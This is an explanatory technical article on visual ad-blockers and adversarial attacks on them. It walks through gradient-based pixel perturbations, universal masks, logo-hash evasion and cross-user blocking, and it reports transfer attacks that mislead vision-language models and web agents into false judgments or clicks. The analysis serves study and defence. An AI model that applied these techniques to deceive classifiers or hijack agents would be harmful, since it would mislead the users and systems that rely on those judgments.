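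In an earlier test on images from news sites, Percival's precision was 97.76%. Half of those images were ads, compared with about one in six on Facebook. If Percival had made errors on Facebook at the same rates as in that test, its precision would still have fallen to about 89% because ads were rarer. The rest of the fall occurred because Facebook's images are harder to classify. Percival always caught the ads in the right-hand column but often missed those in the feed.

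Most of the wrongly removed posts came from brands or from users whose pictures resembled promotions. One came from a page owned by Dell, and the researchers counted it as ordinary content because it wasn't sponsored. Someone who follows Dell for product news would presumably agree, but someone who installed an ad-blocker to avoid marketing might not miss the post. Some of the 68 false positives therefore probably depend on what counts as an ad, but the paper doesn't say how many.

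The researchers also trained a version of Percival on one user's ads, which raised precision to 97.25% and recall to 88.05%. They give few details of that test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last as the user's ads changed.

### Vision-language models

*XBIDetective* tested three versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in late 2025. It gave each model screenshots of a website in Chrome and Firefox and asked whether either contained an ad, not counting pop-ups. One researcher had labelled the correct answers by hand.

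The original model had a precision of 70% and a recall of 90%. A version that reasons before answering had a precision of 72% and a recall of 76%. A third version, further trained on examples from 88 bug reports, caught 98% of the websites with ads, but its precision was 67%. It produced 97 false positives, and the researchers concluded that it often reported ads that weren't there.

The paper doesn't state how many websites this version was tested on, but the number was probably about 693, since 271 of the 1,052 websites in the collection had unusable screenshots and another 88 were used for training. That number also fits the reported accuracy of 85%. If so, about 490 of the tested websites had no ads, and the model wrongly reported an ad on roughly one in five of them.

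This was one yes-or-no answer for a whole website, so it doesn't show how many pictures or posts a blocker would have removed. The models also weren't designed for ad-blocking, and the researchers note that newer models may perform differently.

Minus, which TheGarageDev did design for ad-blocking, performs much better. In a test of 999 web images, it caught 98.0% of the ads and wrongly flagged 11 ordinary images. The developers don't say how many of the 999 were ordinary, so the false alarm rate is unknown, though it must be at least 1.1%. In a separate test of 199 product photographs chosen because they look like ads, Minus wrongly flagged one.

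In a month of live browsing, about 90% to 94% of the elements that Minus covered were ads, so about 6% to 10% of its flashcards hid something else. Live browsing is the most relevant test for users, but the developers ran it themselves and don't name the websites. They also don't report what share of ads Minus caught during live browsing, so it may have achieved its precision partly by leaving more ads in place.

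### Setting the threshold

Developers can reduce wrongful removals without retraining a model by raising its confidence threshold, but the blocker then misses more ads.

To choose a threshold, developers run the model on labelled images and calculate precision and recall at many settings. Suppose a test contains 100 ads. At a threshold of 0.60, a blocker might remove 98 ads and 12 other images, for a precision of 89%. At 0.88, it might remove 90 ads and 3 other images, for a precision of 97%. The higher threshold removes nine fewer ordinary images but lets eight more ads through. The better choice depends on how much worse it is to hide a friend's photograph than to show an ad.

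A little algebra makes this comparison exact. Let *p* be the probability that an image is an ad, *W* the harm of a wrongful removal and *M* the harm of a missed ad. Removing the image has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, and leaving it has an expected harm of *pM*. Removal is the better choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*

If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.60 makes sense when a wrongful removal is 1.5 times as bad as a missed ad, and a threshold of 0.88 when it is about 7.3 times as bad.

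Minus uses the lower threshold for images in advertising slots and the higher one for images on their own. The two thresholds probably make up for the fact that ads are more common in advertising slots, which the model's score can't reflect because it comes from the pixels alone. The other explanation, that readers mind losing an ordinary picture five times as much in one place as in the other, seems unlikely. Minus thus uses an image's surroundings as evidence, much as the page-based detector learned to do, but its developers chose the rule and can change it.

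A higher threshold prevents only low-confidence errors. A screenshot of an ad in a news article may score as high as the ad itself, and any threshold high enough to keep the screenshot would then also let the ad through.

Adding a second check to a model can also reduce wrongful removals while letting more ads through. *Mapping Armenian Paris* (2026) describes a system that finds ads in scanned newspapers of the Armenian diaspora. An object detector marks possible ads, then a vision-language model checks each one and rejects those it classifies as non-ads. On 400 test pages, the check raised precision from 89.7% to 92.7% but lowered recall from 88.4% to 81.8%. It rejected 99 pieces of ordinary text and 191 real ads. In an ad-blocker, those rejections would restore 99 pieces of legitimate content but leave 191 more ads on the screen.

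## Small pixel changes that hide an ad or make other content look like one

A visual ad-blocker that does well on ordinary web pages can still fail almost every time on a page altered to defeat it. Tramèr and colleagues first measured the errors of seven classifiers on unaltered pages from ten news sites, then changed ads, logos and page backgrounds to make the same classifiers fail. They hid ads from all seven, usually with changes that a reader would hardly notice. They also made harmless patches that the classifiers labelled as ads or ad logos.

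### How an attacker finds the right change

A neural network calculates its confidence from the pixel values through a long series of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. Calculus can therefore show how much the confidence would rise or fall if any one colour value in the image increased slightly. The list of these effects for every colour value is called the gradient. Developers use gradients in training to adjust a network's weights so that its answers improve. An attacker uses them to choose pixel changes that make the answer worse, without changing the weights.

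The attacker needs a number to reduce, called the loss. To hide an ad, the loss can simply be the model's confidence that the image shows an ad. The standard method is called projected gradient descent:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero or of small random values.
2. Add it to the image, run the model and calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every value in the perturbation a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
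4. Cut back any value that has passed the cap.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the model gives the wrong answer or further rounds bring no improvement.

In symbols, one round is

δ ← Π(δ − α∇L(x + δ))

where x is the original image, δ the perturbation, L the loss, α the size of the step and Π the operation that cuts δ back to the cap. Suppose the cap is 4 brightness steps, and one pixel is already 3 steps brighter than in the original. If the next round would brighten it by 2 more, the total would be 5, so the attacker sets it to 4.

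Small changes are enough because an image has so many pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose, for simplicity, that changing any one value by one brightness level moves the model's score by 0.00001. If the attacker changes every value by two levels, each in the direction that helps the attack, the score moves by about 3. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by less than 0.01, because most of the effects would cancel out. Real networks don't respond this evenly, so the attacker recalculates the gradient after every step.

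The cap keeps the altered picture looking like the original. Some critics of this kind of research object that real attackers can usually choose a different picture and often don't need to hide their changes. Tramèr and colleagues reply that ad-blocking is an exception, because an ad network has to show the particular ad its client paid for, and the ad has to look right to customers. They also argue that such changes break no ad-disclosure rules, since people can still see the ad and its label.

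*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes the leading attacks on vision-language models as repeated gradient steps under a per-pixel cap, much like the 2019 attacks above.

### Altering the AdChoices logo

Ad-Highlighter looked for the AdChoices logo using average hashing, which shrinks an image and records only whether each pixel is above the mean. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the result, so gradients are little help to an attacker, but simple arithmetic is enough to defeat the method.

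Suppose the logo shrinks to four pixels with brightness values of 250, 250, 10 and 10. Their mean is 130, so the string is 1100. A patch with values of 251, 251, 250 and 250 has a mean of 250.5, so its string is also 1100. The blocker therefore treats the patch as the logo, although a person would see a blank, almost white rectangle. A real hash is longer, but the same method works. The attacker paints the areas where the logo is lighter than its mean in one shade and all the others in a barely darker one.

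To hide a real logo from average hashing, Tramèr and colleagues added up to three transparent rows or columns of pixels at its edge. This shifts the logo within the image file, so its light and dark areas fall in different places when the blocker shrinks the image. The ad shows through the transparent strip, so the logo looks unchanged on the page.

Attacking SIFT, which compares distinctive points in two pictures, needed a different approach. For each point in an image, SIFT finds the two most similar points in the reference logo, the closest at distance d₁ and the next at distance d₂. The point counts as a match if d₁/d₂ is below a fixed limit, meaning that one point in the logo fits clearly better than the rest. If the limit is 0.6 and the distances are 30 and 60, the ratio is 0.5 and the point matches. If the attacker increases d₁ to 45, the ratio becomes 0.75 and the point no longer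 matches.

The researchers hid logos by minimising the sum of d₂/d₁ over the matching points, which raises d₁/d₂ until the matches fail. To create false positives, they maximised the same sum over points that didn't match. This loss is hard to differentiate, so they tested many slightly different versions of the picture and used the results to estimate which way to change it.

The researchers adapted an existing attack on text-recognition programs to target Tesseract, which contains a neural network. In one demonstration, they altered an image of the word "Sponsored" so that Ad-Highlighter's text reader returned "8parisared". That is five single-character edits away from the real word, one more than Ad-Highlighter allowed when it searched for "AdChoices".

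Someone attacking an ad-blocker has the exact model and can tailor small pixel changes to it. This makes the ad-blocker easier to fool than software that solves CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that some websites use to keep out automated programs. The people who design CAPTCHAs don't have the software they are trying to defeat, so they must distort the words enough to confuse any program.

For SIFT and text recognition, the researchers limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 1.5 and 2.0, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. In a logo of 80 by 20 pixels, a perturbation of length 1.5, spread evenly, would change each colour value by about 5.5 steps out of 255. Some logos altered to defeat only one of the methods also defeated the other.

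### Altering a single image or frame

The researchers report that the standard gradient method succeeded in every case against all three classifiers that examine one frame at a time. They needed to change pixels by at most 4 brightness steps for the detector that looks for the AdChoices logo, and by at most 2 for Percival and the large ad classifier. The large classifier missed more than half of the ads even without an attack, which left only 18 to hide.

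They also tested Percival in its own modified browser, on a page with two ordinary ads, one altered ad and two plain boxes. Standard Chromium displayed all five. Percival's browser removed the two ordinary ads but left the altered ad in place and removed both boxes.

This confirms that the attack works in a running browser, where Percival resizes each image before classifying it. The boxes also show that a false positive doesn't have to look like an ad. When the researchers made false positives for the large classifier and for text recognition, nearly opaque black patches worked best.

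The method also works on sound. AdblockRadio is a radio player that classifies short stretches of audio as speech, music or ads, and turns down the volume or changes station during the ads. Tramèr and colleagues added noise to the ads in its demonstration podcast, and the player no longer detected the ads. The noise had about one five-thousandth of the power of the original sound.

### Attacking a detector that receives the whole page

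A page-based detector is harder to attack because the publisher and the ad network each control only part of the screenshot, and neither knows in advance what the other will show.

Calculating a separate perturbation for every combination of page and ad would also be impractical, because a news site publishes new articles all day and an ad network may place the same ad on thousands of sites.

Tramèr and colleagues began with a loss that covers all 10,647 boxes the detector proposes for each screenshot. To hide ads, they minimised

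L(hide) = Σ max(conf − (τ − κ), 0)

where the sum runs over all the boxes, conf is the confidence score of a box, τ is the threshold above which the blocker acts, and κ is a safety margin. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, every box that scores above 0.4 adds to the loss. A box with a score of 0.83 contributes 0.43, one with 0.46 contributes 0.06, and one with 0.2 contributes nothing. The blocker would already ignore the box at 0.46, but the attacker pushes it lower because its score may be a little higher on the next page.

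To create false positives, they used the opposite loss:

L(false positive) = Σ max(τ + κ − conf, 0)

Now every box with a confidence below 0.6 adds to the loss. A box at 0.2 contributes 0.4 and one at 0.45 contributes 0.15, for a total of 0.55. If the next few rounds raise the second box's confidence to 0.55, its contribution falls to 0.05, and the box has already passed the threshold for removal.

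One box scoring above 0.5 is enough for a false positive, so the attacker doesn't have to reduce this second loss to zero, which would require all 10,647 boxes to score at least 0.6. Hiding the ads is harder in this respect, because the blocker still finds an ad if a single box stays above the threshold.

The researchers then looked for a universal perturbation, one pattern that would work on many pages. Instead of reducing the loss for a single page, they reduced its sum over a whole collection:

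minimise Σ L(x ⊙ δ) over all screenshots x in the training set

The symbol ⊙ means applying the perturbation to the page, either by adding it to the pixels in a region or by replacing that region. The main training set contained 200 screenshots of news websites.

If brightening a pixel lowers the loss by 3 on one page and raises it by 1 on another, the total still falls, so training brightens the pixel. A pattern that works only beside one headline lowers the total very little, because that headline doesn't appear on the other 199 pages. Training therefore tends to produce patterns that work whatever the other parties put on the page. The attacker can then use the finished pattern on new pages without recalculating it, so the same training deals with both difficulties. Researchers had already used a similar approach to design physical objects that mislead a camera from many angles.

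Tramèr and colleagues tested the patterns on 20 other screenshots, which shared no websites or ads with the training set. For attacks designed for a single site, they trained on 180 screenshots of the BBC's sports pages and tested on 20 more.

| Change to the page | Who can make it | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly transparent mask over the whole page | Publisher | Various news sites | Hid all ads |
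| Altered background below an ad | Publisher | BBC | Hid all ads |
| One pattern added to every ad | Ad network | BBC | Hid 95% or 100% of ads |
| Mask that produces oversized boxes | Publisher | Various news sites | Disrupted detection on every site |
| Patch in the page footer | Publisher | Various news sites | False positives on 19 of 20 pages |
| Patch in the page header | Publisher | BBC | False positives on all pages |

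### Hiding ads on a whole page

In the most powerful attack, the publisher lays a 99% transparent mask over the entire page, including ads it can't edit because they come from another company's server. Even a black pixel in the mask would darken a white page by less than 3 of 255 brightness steps.

The researchers built the mask by repeating a 20 KB tile across the page, because a mask as large as the screen would be a big file and would suit only one screen size. One styling instruction kept the mask above everything else, and another let clicks pass through it, so links and buttons still worked. The mask still worked in Chrome when they scrolled or resized the visible area. With the mask in place, the detector found none of the ads in the test screenshots.

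An ad-blocker might learn to recognise this use of styling and switch the mask off, so the researchers tried a less obvious version on the BBC's site. They altered only a 40-by-1,020-pixel strip of white background directly below the ad, changing no pixel by more than 3 brightness steps. This hid the ads from the detector on every test page with that layout, because this detector relies heavily on the area around an ad.

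That reliance made the attack harder for an ad network, which controls only the ad. The researchers found it difficult to make one pattern that would hide any ad on any site. They settled for one that an ad network could add to all its ads on the BBC's pages, with changes capped at 4 brightness steps. The paper's table gives the pattern's success rate as 95%, while the text gives 100%. If they counted by screenshot, the difference is one page out of 20.

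### Making the detector find ads that aren't there

To cause false positives, the researchers put an opaque patch in the footer of a page, where it looked like part of the design. The detector falsely identified an ad on 19 of the 20 test pages, and the patch still worked as the user scrolled. On the BBC's site, they hid a smaller patch in the header, and it worked on every page they tested. A publisher can use such a patch as a decoy, detecting an ad-blocker by checking whether the patch disappears.

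Another nearly transparent mask made the detector draw boxes that were far too large, some covering much of the page. On every site, the mask either caused these boxes or made the detector miss the real ads. A blocker that acted on the boxes would hide the article along with everything else, and one that rejected them might have to stop working on that page. The researchers report training this mask with the loss for hiding ads. This is probably a mistake, because creating new boxes requires raising the detector's confidence, which is the aim of the other loss.

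All these false positives affect the publisher's own page, but an attacker can also try to place a box over someone else's content.

The test sets were small, and 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The main test set had two screenshots from each of ten sites, so its pages weren't fully independent. The researchers also attacked their own copy of Sentinel, so their results are good evidence that detectors of this design are vulnerable, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against the original on Facebook.

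### What Percival's position in the browser prevents

Percival is immune to most of the page-wide attacks because it reads each image file before the browser applies the page's styling. A mask over the page or a strip of altered background below an ad does not change the ad's file. Din and colleagues cite protection from such masks as one reason for their design.

The Percival paper acknowledges that the blocker doesn't protect against an ad whose own pixels have been altered. An ad network or advertiser can make that change because it supplies the file, and so could Facebook, which delivers its own ads. A publisher that depends on outside ad networks can't. Percival also ignores images smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, so an ad network could presumably evade it without altering any pixels, by cutting a large ad into small tiles and having the browser place them side by side.

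Percival's position doesn't prevent false positives either. A publisher can save an adversarial box as an image file and put it on its own page, much as Tramèr and colleagues did in their test.

Din and colleagues dispute one interpretation of that test, that an altered image caused Percival to block a harmless one beside it. When they replaced the two images with stock photographs, Percival displayed both, so they conclude that it classifies each image independently. The conference version of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues is consistent with this. It describes both boxes as adversarial and presents the removal of other people's content as an attack on page-based detectors.

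Minus, the current extension that uses a vision-language model, lacks this protection because it classifies screenshots. The screenshot would include a publisher's nearly transparent mask, although nobody seems to have tested whether the mask would change the model's classification.

### Tests since 2019

No published study appears to have tested pixel attacks on an ad-blocker that uses a vision-language model. TheGarageDev reports only how accurate Minus is on ordinary images and websites. *XBIDetective*, which measured how well such models detect ads in screenshots, didn't include an attack.

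The closest later work, *A4* (2020), studies attacks on ad-blockers that learn from web addresses and page structure rather than from images. An attacker targeting these ad-blockers has less freedom than one who alters pixels, because every change must leave a valid page that still loads the ad.

*PP3D* (2025) tests an in-browser visual detector for pages designed to manipulate visitors. The paper attacks the detector using projected gradient descent with full access to the model. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless pages, the detector caught far fewer manipulative pages as the pixel changes grew larger. This suggests that visual detectors in browsers have the same basic weakness they had in 2019, but the paper gives no error rate for ads.

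### Whether small changes still mislead vision-language models

Small pixel changes can hide an ad from a visual ad-blocker, or make other content look like an ad, even when the attacker has no access to the blocker's model. The attacker alters an image to fool public models and hopes it will fool the blocker's model too. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a group that includes Tramèr used several public versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. The attacker chooses a target, such as a picture of a different object, and looks for an altered image x that solves

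maximise Σ sim(f(x), f(target)), subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

x₀ is the original image, f is one of the public models, and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The sum runs over all the public models because a change that misleads several of them is more likely to mislead an unfamiliar one. The researchers normally used a cap of 8 brightness steps and 15,000 rounds of projected gradient descent.

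In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-known historical events so that their embeddings moved closer to the embedding of the text "fake news". They then asked six commercial or openly available models whether the events were real, five times per photograph. The share of answers that called the events fake was 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, 97.5% for Grok 4.2, 67.5% for GPT 5.4 and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

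In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures so that models would mistake each person for another of the ten. Four models failed to identify the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but they identified the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Preventing a correct identification was much easier than causing a particular wrong one. If the same holds for ads, hiding an ad may be easier than making a family photograph look like one, because the altered ad could resemble almost anything else. The difference may be smaller for ad-blockers, though, because they only classify content as an ad or not an ad.

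The example closest to ad-blocking involved ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in AI agent. The researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a toy watch made of sweets, altered to look like an Apple Watch to the model. They gave the screenshot to Atlas, which recommended the toy and called it "more premium" than the others. As in the 2019 page attacks, the attacker changed only part of the screenshot, but this was a single demonstration without a success rate.

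In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reported higher success rates with a cap of 16 brightness steps. They altered 100 images without querying the target models, then asked each model to describe them. By their main measure, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That measure is lenient, since it requires only modest similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image. A second measure counted how many of three keywords chosen for each target appeared in the description. All three appeared in only 19% of cases for GPT-5, 16% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. The models often described something like the target but missed some of its details, though a rough resemblance might be enough for an attack on an ad-blocker to work.

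### How far this evidence applies to ads

Transfer attacks generally need larger changes than the 2 to 4 brightness steps that were enough in 2019. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the cap to 4 in the test with public figures, the models almost never named the attacker's choice. But when they altered the image of an Apple Watch to resemble a toy, under the same cap, most of the models chose a Samsung watch over it. Changes of 8 steps are sometimes visible, especially in large, sharp images, and an advertiser may not want a faint pattern across a product photograph.

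Text also makes an image harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues had to raise the cap to 32 steps for pictures of medicine boxes, probably because the models could read the names on them. When they altered the photograph in a screenshot of a news article but not the text, the attack failed on every model. Many ads contain a brand name, a price and a slogan, so they may resist transfer attacks better than a photograph without text would.

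Models also vary widely in how well they resist attack. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked several small, openly available models and succeeded only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, whatever the cap. Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small changes but became much more vulnerable as the cap rose. But a low success rate may reflect the choice of attack as much as the strength of the model. A different attack worked about 92% of the time on Phi-3-Vision, an earlier model in the same family.

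That result comes from Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. A web agent is a program that uses a model to browse and click on a user's behalf. The attacker in this study has full access to the model beforehand but controls only one image on the page, such as a product photograph. The attacker doesn't know where the image will appear or which products will be next to it.

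Han and colleagues dealt with this much as Tramèr and colleagues had. In each training round, they put the altered image in a different position on the page, surrounded it with different products, and adjusted it to make the agent more likely to click on it. With changes capped at 16 brightness steps, agents that had previously chosen another item clicked on the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average. That figure is for versions of the pages used in training, so it may overstate success on new ones. The attack worked less well on home-service websites, where the pictures were smaller. *WebInject (2025)* covers attackers who own the page and can alter all of it, as with the 2019 mask.

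An attack on Minus could also start with access to the model, because TheGarageDev offers its weights for download. The developers trained only the part of the model that handles language, so the part that processes images is the same as in the public model they started from, apart from the compression they applied to make it run in a browser. An attacker could study the image part without installing Minus.

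The attacker would try to change the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". For example, an ad with scores of 4.0 and 2.5 has a gap of 1.5. To hide the ad in an advertising slot, where Minus acts at 0.60, the attacker would need to reduce the gap to just under 0.41.

For a false positive, suppose an ordinary photograph has a gap of −1.0, or a probability of about 0.27. On its own, it would need a gap of about 1.99 to reach the threshold of 0.88, an increase of almost 3. In a container that looks like an advertising slot, an increase of about 1.4 would be enough. A publisher that wanted Minus to remove the photograph could therefore roughly halve the increase needed by putting it in such a container.

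The size of the perturbation this would take is unknown, but the developers report that the way a browser resizes an image can shift the model's score in borderline cases, such as certain cookie notices. Small accidental pixel changes therefore already affect some of its decisions.

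## Content posted by one user that removes another user's

In an example by Tramèr and colleagues, a Facebook user named Jerry uploads a photograph with slightly altered pixels. When it appears next to a post by another user, Tom, a visual ad-blocker labels Tom's post as an ad and removes it, while Jerry's photograph stays on screen.

In cross-boundary blocking, one party's content makes an ad-blocker remove another party's content. In an evasion attack, someone alters an ad so that the blocker leaves it in place. A decoy makes the blocker remove something harmless, but that content belongs to the website that planted it. These differences are easy to miss, and in 2018 Vice captioned the Jerry and Tom picture as if the blocker had removed Jerry's own image.

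### The 2019 demonstration

Tramèr and colleagues ran their copy of Sentinel, the page-based detector, on a screenshot containing Jerry's altered picture and Tom's post. The detector drew a box over Tom's post, and a blocker acting on that box would hide the post.

Tom's post is blocked only for people who use that blocker and have both posts on screen, though the paper describes it as blocked "in every user's browser". The post stays on Facebook's servers, and everyone else can still read it. If Tom doesn't use the blocker, he will see nothing wrong.

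The researchers give only one example of this attack and report no success rate for it, though they do for their other attacks on whole pages. They describe the picture on their code page as a "mock Facebook screenshot", so they didn't run the attack on the live site. They had also trained the detector on news websites, which look quite different from a Facebook feed. The example shows that the attack is possible against this detector, but not how often it would work. Websites also often resize and compress uploaded photographs, which might weaken the pattern.

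### Why the box lands on Tom's post

The detector uses the whole screenshot to score each of its 10,647 possible boxes, so Jerry's pixels affect the scores of boxes over Tom's post even though Jerry can't change the post itself.

If the screen is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and Jerry's photograph is 500 by 500, the photograph takes up about 12% of the screenshot. If Tom's post takes up a quarter of the screenshot, about 2,660 of the possible boxes have their centres in the post. Jerry needs only one of those boxes to roughly fit the post and score above 0.5. Jerry could find the right pixel changes with the same gradient method as for other false positives, but aim to raise only the scores of boxes in that area.

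Tramèr and colleagues conclude that with any object detector applied to web pages, one user's content can cause another's to be removed, because these detectors are designed to use the full image.

The attack on the BBC's website, which hid ads from the detector by altering only the background below them, is better evidence for this than the single Facebook example. But that attack stopped the detector from drawing a box, while Jerry has to make it draw a new one in a particular place, which may be harder.

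The position of Tom's post on the page probably matters too. The researchers' false-positive patch in the page footer needed changes of up to 32 brightness steps, compared with 3 or 4 in the attacks on the BBC's pages. They suggest this was because ads are uncommon at the bottom of a page. If so, Jerry would need a stronger, more visible pattern when Tom's post is in a position where ads were rare in the detector's training data.

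### The boundary between one party's content and another's

Web browsers limit how content from one source can affect content from another. The main rule is the same-origin policy. Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard that defines the term, explains that two addresses have the same origin if they share three things:

- the scheme, such as http or https
- the host, such as example.com
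- the port, a number that identifies a particular service on the host

*Same Origin Policy*, a guide from the World Wide Web Consortium, gives the example of a document at http://example.com that tries to access the DOM of one at https://example.com. The browser blocks this because the schemes and ports differ. The same policy normally prevents an ad that an ad network delivers in an iframe from reading or changing the newspaper article around it.

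An ad-blocking extension is exempt from this restriction because it couldn't otherwise remove ads from other companies' servers. Google's *Content scripts* explains that an extension can run code inside a web page to read and change its content. When an extension asks for access to every website, Chrome warns that it can "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", according to Google's *Permission warnings*.

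If the blocker decides what to remove by looking at a screenshot of the whole page, anyone who controls part of that screenshot can influence what it removes elsewhere on the page. An advertiser whose code can't change the article could still supply an image that makes the blocker hide the article.

Jerry and Tom's case differs slightly because both posts are on the same Facebook page, so the same-origin policy doesn't separate them. Barth describes a similar problem at universities that host every student's website under one address. The browser treats those websites as one origin, although the students may not trust one another.

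Tom has other protection, since Facebook gives Jerry no button for deleting Tom's post and browsers treat an image as passive content that can't act on the page. A script, by contrast, can reach everything in its origin, which is why a website can accept photographs from strangers much more safely than it can accept code.

Barth warns designers of new web features not to give such passive files any power over the page, because existing websites rely on these files having none. A page-based ad-blocker in effect gives them that power. Facebook has had no reason to check whether one user's photograph might remove another user's post, because a photograph can't do that without such a blocker.

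The attack hides Tom's post only from people who use the blocker, and it doesn't let Jerry read Tom's messages or post in Tom's name.

### What the attacker needs

For the attack to matter outside a demonstration, five things have to be true:

1. The attacker's and the victim's content appear on the same page at the same time.
2. The attacker can predict roughly where the victim's content will be.
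3. The attacker has the blocker's model, or one similar enough to prepare the attack.
4. The model uses both people's pixels to reach a single result.
5. Enough of the victim's audience uses the blocker.

**Sharing a page.** Facebook selects posts separately for each user, so Jerry's photograph and Tom's post will appear together in only some feeds. Replies are easier to exploit because a website usually shows them below the post they answer. A publisher's or advertiser's content may also appear alongside the victim's every time the page loads.

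An attacker who can't predict the position of the other user's post can train the pattern on many layouts, as in the other page-based attacks. Tramèr and colleagues add that an attacker could use a script to detect the visitor's browser and window size, then deliver a pattern made for that combination. A publisher can do this, but someone who only uploads photographs to Facebook can't run scripts there. Jerry would need one picture that works on phones, laptops and large monitors, with Tom's post above it on some screens and below it on others. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

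Having the model is the easiest condition for an attacker to meet, because most of these blockers run on the user's own computer. AdGuard's experimental extension can instead send pictures to a model on a company's servers, in which case the attacker would need a transfer attack.

The blocker's design determines whether the model processes both users' pixels together. The table compares the three original designs and the newer blockers that use a vision-language model to classify one element at a time.

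| Design | What the model classifies | Could Jerry's picture remove Tom's post? |
|---|---|---|
| Element-based, such as Ad-Highlighter | One small image | Only if the blocker then removes a larger area that contains Tom's post (inference) |
| Frame-based, using screenshots of iframes | One frame | Only if both people's content is in the frame (inference) |
| Percival | One image file | No, because it clears only the image it has classified |
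| Page-based, such as the copy of Sentinel | Everything in the screenshot | Yes, in one demonstration |
| One element at a time, such as Minus | A screenshot of one element | Only if the element contains both people's content (inference) |

Tramèr and colleagues reason that in designs that aren't page-based, each input usually comes from a single party. This is true of most ads, but there are plausible exceptions on websites where users post content.

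Suppose a news site loads all its readers' comments in one iframe. A frame-based blocker would take a single screenshot of them, so one commenter's altered picture could make it remove the whole discussion. A blocker that searches for the AdChoices logo could also remove the discussion if someone posted a picture that matched the logo, because it would remove the frame containing the picture.

Minus could have a similar problem if it took a screenshot of a post together with its replies, because a picture in one reply would then be part of what the model classifies. In all these cases, the attacker's own content would disappear too. Someone who wanted to silence a discussion might accept that, but it wouldn't suit a company trying to keep its product on the screen.

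Percival classifies each image separately, which rules out this attack. But Din and colleagues also suggested hiding the whole element around a blocked image on the next visit. That could weaken the protection, because an altered image could then cause another user's text to be hidden if it were in the same element.

Few people currently use any of these products, but that would change if a large ad-blocker adopted page-based detection. Din and colleagues cite an estimate that 615 million devices had ad-blockers in February 2017.

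Even then, the attack would reach only part of the victim's audience. Suppose 1,000 people view Tom's post and 22% of them use an ad-blocker, which is the share of regular web users that Tramèr and colleagues cite from a 2015 study. The other figures here are invented. If one in ten of those people uses the vulnerable blocker, half of them have both posts on the screen, and the attack works 80% of the time, then

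1,000 × 0.22 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 9

Nine people would not see Tom's post, but the result would be more serious on a page where millions of people see the same two items side by side.

### Rivals, replies and corrections

On a shopping website, a seller could alter a product photograph so that the ad-blocker covers the listing next to it. The seller has a financial motive, and listings often form a regular grid, which makes the neighbouring listing's position easier to predict. The rival in that position would vary between searches, but the seller may not mind which one is hidden.

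This case is less clear if the rival paid for its position. EasyList's maintainers try to block sponsored listings, so hiding one would be correct by their definition of an ad, even though an attacker caused it. But if the attacker's own listing is also sponsored and stays in place, the blocker is removing one company's ads and leaving another's, and it would be odd to call that a success just because the removed listing was an ad.

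A political argument could give an attacker a more predictable layout. A critic's reply to a candidate's post usually appears below it, so the candidate could try to use the picture in the post to make the blocker cover the reply. However, a short written reply is a small target. The researchers' copy of Sentinel missed ads less than 100 pixels high because its training data left them out, so it may rarely draw boxes small enough to cover one line of text.

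The critic could try the reverse attack, using a picture in the reply to hide the candidate's post, which would be a larger target. If the blocker removes a post and its replies together, the critic could also make the whole exchange disappear, including the critic's own reply.

Perhaps the most worrying case is the removal of a correction that a website has placed below a misleading picture. If the correction accompanies the picture wherever people share it, the attacker who posted the picture can predict where the correction will be and already controls the pixels next to it. Users of the blocker would see the false claim without the correction, and they would have no reason to think anything was missing.

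The note's small size might again protect it. The attack would also defeat its own purpose if a blocker removed the picture and the note as one element.

Proving that any of this was deliberate would be hard, because visual ad-blockers also remove ordinary posts by accident. An investigator could run the same blocker on the page with the suspicious picture and then with an ordinary one in its place. If the other user's content disappeared only with the suspicious picture, that would be good evidence that the picture caused the removal, though it wouldn't show what the poster intended.

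### Making a blocker click links

A blocker that can click on content as well as remove it gives attackers another opportunity. To check whether a Facebook post was an ad, Ad-Highlighter looked for a link with the text "Sponsored", simulated a click on it and followed any redirects to see whether they led to Facebook's page about ads.

Tramèr and colleagues realised that an ordinary user could create such a link without altering any pixels:

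1. The attacker makes a web page with the title "Sponsored", or finds an address that leads to one.
2. The attacker posts its address on Facebook.
3. Facebook turns the address into a link that shows the page's title.
4. Ad-Highlighter finds the word "Sponsored" and clicks the link in the browser of anyone who views the post.

The viewer's browser would then send a request to an address the attacker chose, even though the viewer hadn't clicked anything. An attacker could use this to collect payments for fake ad clicks or to flood a website with traffic. Even if all of Ad-Highlighter's roughly 30,000 users viewed the post once, the added traffic would be small for a large website.

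Cross-site request forgery could do more harm to each user. In this attack, the browser sends a website a request that the user didn't intend to make. If the user is logged in and the website doesn't check where the request came from, the website may carry it out as if the user had intended it. The same-origin policy offers little protection because it mainly stops one site from reading another's information. W3C explains that a ban on sending requests to other sites would also ban ordinary links between sites.

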